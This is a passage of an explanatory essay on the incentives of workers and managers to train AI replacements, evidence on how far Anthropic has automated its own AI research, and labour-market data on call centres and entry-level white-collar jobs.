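Refusing to train the system can also put a worker's job at risk. In the survey that Fortune covered, 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI. An employee at such a company who refuses may only be dismissed sooner. Such a worker might instead use the tools visibly every day but keep the most valuable exceptions out of the record.

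Workers can also benefit from cooperating. Sarah O'Connor argues in The Straits Times that workers who help build a tool can make it useful to themselves, and that a more productive company may offer them better pay and more interesting roles. Experts also have leverage while their knowledge is scarce. At Bridgewater Associates, general-purpose models identified relevant financial news correctly only about 50% of the time, and better prompts did not help. A smaller model trained with the firm's own experts reached about 85%. The experts could have used that gain of roughly 35 percentage points to bargain. O'Connor reports that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use such leverage.

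Contractors face a simpler decision because they are not risking a job at the company whose model they train. An employer whose own staff refuse can therefore hire a contractor as the second worker in the example. This is easiest when a whole profession shares the skill. The Reuters Institute describes much of the training work as editorial, such as judging whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured, and thousands of journalists can do that. It is harder to find a contractor who knows one company's customers and software.

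### What managers stand to gain

Managers often decide whether to automate work that they don't do themselves, so they can save money without giving up any knowledge of their own. An executive whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in August described a "company brain", a shared memory that lets AI agents work like well-trained employees. He said a manager could use it to replace a team of ten with two people who make decisions and one who checks the AI's work. He also said that, for employees, building such a system is "putting a sword on your neck". His staffing numbers are a forecast rather than a company's actual results.

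Some managers would make this trade reluctantly. The economist Jason Furman, who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that if he had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues objected, but he stands by his answer in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026). He does worry about people who learn the profession by doing the work those staff do. The manager who saves on junior staff this year may not be the one who needs experienced staff in ten years.

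Managers have something to lose as well. Their pay and standing often depend on the size of their team, and a system that makes routine decisions can take over part of their authority. They also make promises they may not be able to keep. A team leader can sincerely tell the support engineer that nobody will lose a job, and a new director can still cut the budget a year later. Fast Company advises employers to say openly if they plan to reduce headcount, make credible commitments to the people whose expertise they want, and give them a share of the savings. A commitment in a contract would survive a change of director.

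Competition makes it harder for a company to hold back from automating. If a rival can run customer support with three people instead of ten, it can lower its prices. A company that keeps all ten must accept smaller profits or lose customers. If both automate, much of the saving may go to customers through lower prices, and neither gets far ahead. Each may still prefer to automate whatever the other does, to gain an advantage or to avoid falling behind. The two support engineers are in a different position, since each would prefer to refuse if the other were certain to do so.

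Competition also limits what workers can achieve within one company. Even if every engineer there refuses to train the system, a cheaper rival with more willing staff may take the company's customers, and the engineers could still lose their jobs.

### Why AI company staff seldom resist

The models suggest why few engineers and researchers at AI companies would obstruct the automation of their own work, but these reasons are inferred from incentives, not from measurements of motives.

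Many AI company employees own shares, which can work like a completion payment. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $1 million and expects automated AI research to raise their price by 30%. The gain would be $300,000, the same as the bonus in the engineer's example. Shares also avoid the dispute over whose cooperation completed the system, because a higher price benefits every shareholder. They are riskier than a bonus, since the price can fall for reasons unrelated to the researcher's work.

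A researcher may also have little worker rent to lose. If several rivals would offer similar pay, a researcher who loses the present job faces only the trouble of moving. This protection lasts only while the rivals still need researchers, so if automation succeeds everywhere at once, the other offers disappear along with the job.

People may also cooperate because the work interests them. The first tasks to be automated are often repetitive, and an engineer who no longer fixes small bugs has more time for unsolved problems, including how to automate AI research. Belief in the mission can matter even more. An employee who believes that advanced AI will speed up medicine may see a faster handover as a benefit in itself. One who worries about the technology may prefer that careful people build it, which is the reason Anthropic has long given for developing frontier models.

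Meta is a partial exception. Its employees petitioned against the recording programme while, as Gans and Landry note, the company was cutting about 10% of its workforce. The models would predict resistance when a company demands its employees' knowledge without reward during layoffs, even if those employees might otherwise welcome AI.

Staff who don't openly resist may still disagree. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputation. Such silence weakens the case for joining an AI company to make it safer, because a careful employee who never speaks up has little influence on what the company builds.

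### Would someone else do it anyway?

Workers and companies often justify training AI replacements by saying that someone else would do it if they refused. Yamani, the founder of the company Action Model, uses this argument to recruit people to train AI copies of themselves. He told Rolling Stone UK that replacement is "an inevitability", and that people can either wait for big technology companies to do it or earn an income when others use their copy. His business depends on people accepting this argument. Competition could also reduce the promised income, because if a hundred support engineers offer nearly identical copies, customers can choose the cheapest.

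The argument that one person's refusal makes little difference is strongest when the knowledge is common. Programmers had already published so many examples of their work that a single programmer's refusal could hardly have kept models from learning to code. The argument is much weaker for someone with rare tacit knowledge. If only one engineer knows why a password reset hides a slow clock, nobody else can teach that to a model until they discover it too.

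Refusing can delay automation even when someone else is certain to do the work eventually. Suppose the support engineer's refusal delays the system from the end of the second year to the end of the third. The extra year in the job is worth about $23,000 in today's money, which is less than the company's offer of $50,000, so accepting is still the better financial choice. If the AI system is potentially dangerous, a year's delay could also help people outside the company by giving them time to prepare. The researcher who caused the delay would bear most of the personal loss but receive only a small part of that benefit.

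The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In the team of eleven engineers, each might be willing to refuse if the others did, but accept because they expect at least one of the others to accept. Once several have accepted, each can correctly say that the system would have existed without them, even though the group could have refused together.

The effect of a researcher leaving an AI company also depends on who would replace them. If an equally skilled and careful person would take the job next month, resigning changes little. Leaving could make things worse if the replacement would be less careful, or slow the company down if the researcher has rare skills. Knowing that someone else would do the job is therefore not enough to decide whether a particular researcher should stay.

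AI companies make the same argument about each other. A company that stops automating its research while its rivals continue may lose customers, staff and influence without slowing the field much. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that requires rivals to stop too.

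## How much of their work have AI researchers and engineers handed over?

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers used AI for much of their work but fully handed over little of it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them, interviewed 53, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent. On average, staff used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They worked interactively with Claude and checked its output, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences.

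The transcripts, from February and August 2025, show that the handover was already speeding up. Claude's longest run without human input in a session rose from an average of about 10 actions in February to 21 in August, while the average number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. Staff also gave Claude harder work. The share of sessions spent on designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, and the share spent on building new features rose from 14% to 37%.

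Staff preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, dull or low-stakes. They kept high-level design and anything that depended on knowing the organisation. One engineer described a "cold start problem", in which explaining how the team's code worked would take longer than doing the job. A security engineer called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", because it took experience to see what was wrong with it. Many interviewees expected to delegate more as models improved.

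The staff estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive, but not all the extra output was equally valuable. They said 27% of the work they did with Claude, including interactive dashboards and small tools, would not have been done without it. If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150 and Claude helped with 59% of the new total, about 24 units, or nearly half the gain, would be work that nobody would otherwise have done. The respondents may also have been unusually keen on Claude. About half volunteered through internal chat channels, and none answered anonymously.

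### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers merged into its shared code. It also reports that the amount of code merged per engineer had risen to about eight times its earlier level.

This does not mean that engineers had become eight times as productive. A ten-line correction that saves a week of computing time is worth more than a 2,000-line dashboard that two people open once, but the dashboard adds 200 times as many lines to the count. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, even though they write only a tenth of the code themselves, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code.

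More code also creates more work, because reviewing it takes time and later changes have to fit in with it. Some of the staff Anthropic surveyed in 2025 spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up or understand its code.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that measures who does the work rather than how much code is produced. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents for July. The company sorted the tasks into 542 groups at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind an automation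 level.

The automation levels come from Epoch AI and resemble the ratings for self-driving cars. They start at AL0, where no AI is involved, and rise through assistance and collaboration. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works without human involvement. For example, a researcher may want to know whether more worked examples in the training data would improve a small model's arithmetic. In a collaboration, the researcher and Claude would design the test together and split the coding. If Claude led the work, the researcher would ask the question, and Claude would write the code, run the test and report the result.

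By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. A task counts as led only once it crosses a threshold, so if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it by August. The sample also depends on what people wrote down. If two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, there may be no record of it, and such decisions are among those staff are least willing to delegate. The index may therefore overstate how much of the whole research process Claude leads.

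Using Claude as the judge is practical with so many tasks, but one Claude model is then rating another's contribution, partly from records that Claude helped write. Comparing the judge's ratings with staff ratings can catch careless ratings, but not errors that the judge and staff share, such as taking a long, tidy report as a sign that Claude did most of the thinking.

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its account of the system that month covered how often people had to intervene. Interventions are easier to count than automation levels are to assign, but the count can't be converted into a share of work like Anthropic's 26%. An agent may run for a week without interruption because it is doing excellent work or because its supervisor has stopped looking. A researcher may interrupt an agent five times in a day to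 correct its mistakes or to add ideas to a project that is going well.

### Can developers tell how much faster they are?

Staff estimates of productivity deserve caution because experienced programmers have badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, ran a trial with 16 open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

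That result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code very well. Anthropic pointed out that its staff avoided using Claude for much the same kinds of task, so they may have gained more. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

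By then, the trial method had become unreliable, as METR (2026) explained in its progress report. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without it. The trial therefore included too few of the tasks where AI helps most, and the measured gain was probably too small. METR could no longer find a fair comparison group because the developers had changed how they worked.

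Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of research ability had become too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees it had surveyed, as METR noted in its updated review.

In its original review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public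 report that the model had automated a major field.

### Is Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

A company can measure how fast its models improve instead of asking people how fast they work. Anthropic has used this approach to set a warning threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

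In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast. The public statement was therefore defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more.

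In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published a much larger study on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

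The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including unreleased internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and progress was otherwise unchanged.

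The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

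METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce a model, did not cause it. Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers. Readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, though it is more credible than a company's own announcement because METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions.

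METR also found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up from their internal models at about twelvefold. METR estimates that the models themselves are improving only twice as fast. Both estimates could be roughly right, because the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about computers in 1967, and it applies equally to people's work.

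Suppose AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, while the accelerated part now takes p/s. The whole project therefore runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. For example, AI might speed up 90 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 hours remain, so the project now takes 19 hours and runs about 5.3 times as fast. The untouched tenth of the work fills more than half of the remaining time.

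| Share of work that AI makes ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Share of remaining time spent on untouched work | Speed-up if AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 91% | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 71% | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53% | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 9% | 100 times |

The final column shows how much the remaining human work limits the total speed-up. If people still do a tenth of a project at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI cannot make the whole project more than ten times as fast. A true twelvefold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least eleven-twelfths of the old work. In the 100-hour project, doubling the AI's speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold would cut the total from 19 hours to 14.5. Extending the original AI to half of the untouched work would save the same amount.

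The law assumes that the project stays the same. A researcher who can run an analysis in minutes may run twenty instead of one, and may find something a single analysis would have missed, in which case the law understates the benefit. It can also overstate the benefit if checking AI's work adds hours that the old project didn't need.

Computers do some of the remaining work. A researcher may write an experiment in an hour and then wait a week for it to run. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, uses a simple two-step model to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to double a company's progress.

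In Cotra's model, capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one point of progress a year. If compute still contributes one point, doubling total progress from two points to four would require methods to contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra considers a speedup in methods of 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

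Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress in methods is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If compute is unchanged, improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the staff's own twelvefold estimate, but it is weak confirmation, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and METR's trial showed that developers' impressions can differ greatly from measured times.

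Progress in the model also depends on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. In his version of the model, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experiment compute both triple, methods improve three times as fast. If only labour triples, they improve about 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). By this calculation, AI labour alone accounts for about 0.8 of the increase of 2, or roughly 40%, and Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

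His argument does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiment compute is a separate quantity. Its weak point is that he infers the extra experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives. If the company bought more computers because AI had made its researchers faster, one could also count the resulting progress as an effect of AI. For forecasting, it matters more that such progress would slow if the company could not get more chips.

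### Choosing what to do next

People at AI companies still do much of the work of choosing goals and judging results. Under Amdahl's law, this work would limit the overall speed-up if AI could not take it over, so researchers have begun to test whether models can choose well.

Anthropic's June essay compared Claude with the company's researchers at picking the next step in a research project. Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, but only about 20% of the time when the researcher had made a strong choice.

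The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many of the sampled human choices were weak. If a quarter of the human choices had been strong, Claude would have needed to win about 79% of the remaining comparisons to reach 64%. A model with this record could be useful for a second opinion because it often improves on a poor plan, but it shouldn't replace a good researcher, since it would usually swap a strong plan for a weaker one. Researchers also rarely know in advance which of their plans are strong, so someone still has to judge whether to take Claude's advice.

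Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, published in August 2026, tests judgement more directly. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

The test is small, so a score of 60% means only about 55 correct answers, compared with 46 expected from guessing. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been little better than chance. The top scorer among several models is also more likely to have been lucky. In a November rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had become much better at programming in the meantime but had not visibly improved on this test.

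But *TASTE* measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would have worked, and even people reach only 77%. A model with mediocre judgement could also do useful research if it could try many ideas and reliably recognise success. One Anthropic researcher in the 2025 study compared running many copies of Claude at once to having "a million horses" rather than a faster car. Trying many ideas works best when experiments are cheap and have a clear score. It helps much less when each experiment takes weeks on thousands of chips, because a company can afford only a few and has to choose them well.

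### When could the rest follow?

Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI's goal is to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company goal is weaker evidence than a forecast because it also serves to motivate staff and attract investors.

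The index is of little use for forecasting, because its two published values for the share of work that Claude leads are consistent with very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it had instead kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100% in about November 2026. Even 100% would not mean full automation, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The share at AL5 was zero in August, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

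Cotra makes a more general argument for a short timeline. Better models make researchers faster, and faster researchers build better models sooner. She says that if we assume this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. In her own model, new ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old rate, and rise faster still for progress to accelerate further.

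Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Sceptics can point to several. Experiments need chips, and a company can't add chips as easily as it can start another agent. Research judgement has barely improved on the available tests. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models, which makes recent progress harder to measure. METR acknowledges that the acceleration could be smaller than it looks, for instance if the years it used for comparison were unusually slow.

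Sceptics have nevertheless predicted poorly over the past year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. By November, even METR's estimate with all developers' models included was above that range.

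## What happens to the jobs?

By mid-2026, US payroll data showed no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI, but employers were hiring fewer young people for work that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. AI's effect on a job depends largely on what the employer does with the time saved.

### From saved time to lost jobs

Suppose AI lets each of a company's 100 support engineers handle twice as many complaints. The company could dismiss half of them, or it could stop replacing those who leave. If 15% leave each year, the team would shrink to about 52 in four years without any dismissals. The company could also keep all 100 posts but pay new engineers less, because the work now takes less expertise. Or it could find more work for them, for instance by charging less to attract more customers. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour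 research group, similarly writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that automation may free people for better tasks, uncover new demand, or simply save the employer money.

New demand keeps people employed only if sales rise enough when prices fall. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per engineer rises by a factor of g and the price falls in proportion, sales rise by a factor of g^ε. The company then needs g^(ε − 1) times as many engineers, which is more than before only if ε is greater than 1.

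| Rise in output per engineer | Engineers needed if the price stays the same | If ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 87 | 93 | 100 | 107 |
| 50% | 67 | 82 | 100 | 122 |
| 100% | 50 | 71 | 100 | 141 |

The 15% gain in the first row was measured in a 2025 study of AI assistance in customer support, which the economist JC Punongbayan cites in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The elasticities are invented. The formula also assumes that every complaint still needs an engineer. Once AI can resolve complaints alone, extra demand may create no jobs.

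### Call centres

Call centres are a good test because they were an early target for chatbots. Optimists expect demand to grow. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune in May 2026 that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The magazine also cites an earlier study in which machine translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

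*Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues the opposite, that the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed. A customer whose data transfer works has no reason to call support, however cheap the call. The essay puts the cost of a human-handled call at $2 to $10 and predicts that AI will do it for pennies. It also acknowledges that some companies dismissed their call center workers and rehired them shortly afterwards because the technology was not ready.

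*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, but it does not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes specific to call centres, such as better self-service websites.

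Yet Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The decline began in high-income countries, so some of their work may have moved to the Philippines. Punongbayan warns that a growing total can hide displacement, since hiring might have been stronger without automation.

People who leave call centres rarely move into better-paid work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of movers went into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

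### The missing office workers

White-collar employment in the United States looks weak. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–19 trend. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, rather than to layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

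The 1.5 million is the difference between a projected 33.4 million white-collar jobs and an actual total of about 31.9 million, so it depends heavily on the projection. If job growth without AI would have been 0.3 percentage points a year slower than projected after 2019, the gap would shrink by nearly half. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

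Their figures on job postings point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on entry-level work comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first published in August 2025. It used ADP data to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

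Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs these young workers held in the exposed groups, 89 remained, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. The same calculation gave 15% on data to July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed groups grew by about 10%.

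Employers did this by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Announcements of job cuts are therefore a poor guide to this kind of displacement.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly have the model do the task from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. One would expect this pattern if AI caused the decline, although the conversations don't show whose work the model is doing.

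### How much of it did AI cause?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* makes no causal claim, and its checks show why. The gap remains without technology firms and computer occupations, or after adjusting for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but it shrinks after adjusting for education. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9, and adding the other adjustments reduces it to 8, an estimate uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero.

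That may mean the problem is in the graduate job market generally. It may also mean that the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. The paper leaves both possibilities open.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same objection. However, the payroll gap kept widening into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The earlier decline had also only returned exposed occupations to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022.

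Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In government records on employers, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to other industries and older workers. Similar relative declines occurred around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions (about 15% and 18%), when generative AI was not a factor. Older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell relative to other industries around those recessions, but it did not clearly do so in the recent period. In a national household survey, the estimated relative decline for young workers was 12% by one method and 2% by another.

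A better test compares companies that adopted AI with companies that didn't, but the results so far conflict. Meng and Chen cite one study in which American adopters slowed their junior hiring, and another that links the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) notes that the decline in young workers' employment in Denmark was not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. Adopters may also have been growing faster or cutting costs harder before adopting AI, which would skew the comparison.

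AI probably accounts for some of the weakness in entry-level hiring, though nobody has shown convincingly how much. The evidence is that the gap has kept growing and is largest where people use AI to replace work.

Employers' own explanations don't settle the matter. Revelio Labs reports that the call centre operator TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts, and that the head of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could reduce customer support costs by 25% to 50%. These are plans and sales prospects, not counts of jobs that AI has taken over. Executives who have to cut staff anyway may credit AI because efficiency sounds better to investors than falling sales, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering the remaining staff.

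An employer can also cut jobs because of AI that doesn't work yet. A manager who expects next year's model to draft routine replies may decide not to hire a junior engineer this year. AI is then a cause of the lost job, even if the model turns out to be useless and the remaining staff draft the replies themselves.

### Lower pay

Automation could reduce pay without reducing the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of a pay effect in base salaries. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The study, done for the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter lost the most, while top earners saw no significant change. Low-paid Americans had unusually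 large raises just after the pandemic, so part of the later slowdown may be a return to normal.

People can also earn less even when no job's salary changes. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that for new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. For example, if a company stops hiring for a support job that pays $60,000, a graduate who would have taken it might work in a shop for $45,000 instead. The graduate earns $15,000 less, but payroll records for the support job show stable pay.

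### Where will the next experts come from?

Junior employees do simple work partly to learn harder work. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide argues that automating this simple work can interrupt the passing on of tacit knowledge even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In Ide's model, people spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts. A novice works for one expert, learns what that expert knows, and later teaches it to others. The model's economy grows because the best experts each have several novices, who spread their methods.

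Suppose the best support engineer in a city trains five juniors and a mediocre one trains none. AI then takes over some routine work, so the best engineer needs only three juniors. The other two join the mediocre engineer, who can now take on more work. The city still has five juniors and handles more complaints than before, but only three of them learn why a password reset can hide a slow clock. The other two won't be able to teach this to the juniors they one day train.

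The two juniors would gain from paying the best engineer to keep them, because the training would raise their later earnings. But in Ide's model they have no savings, and they can't borrow against their knowledge because a bank could neither inspect nor repossess it. They can offer only their labour, at a wage no lower than zero, and AI has made that labour less valuable. The company therefore leaves out part of the training's value when it decides whether to keep them.

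Automation could instead increase the number of juniors who learn the good methods. If it saves the best engineer enough supervision time to run two teams of three, six juniors learn them instead of five. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this expansion, but says the data do not yet show where the affected juniors end up.

In an earlier version of the model, automating 5% of entry-level tasks would slow long-run US growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% would slow it by more than 0.3 points, according to *Learning by Doing* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A loss of 0.3 points a year would leave output about 9% lower after 30 years, before counting the immediate gain from automation. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

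The most doubtful assumption is that novices can learn only from the expert they work for. In the 2025 customer support study, the least experienced workers gained most from AI assistance, so a good tool may pass on some of what a mentor would have taught. But juniors may learn little from a tool that gives them the answer. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck distinguishes this danger from the loss of "gateway" jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer service, that lead to better-paid work. Employers could keep these jobs but leave so little thinking in them that they no longer prepare anyone for the next job.

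### Managers

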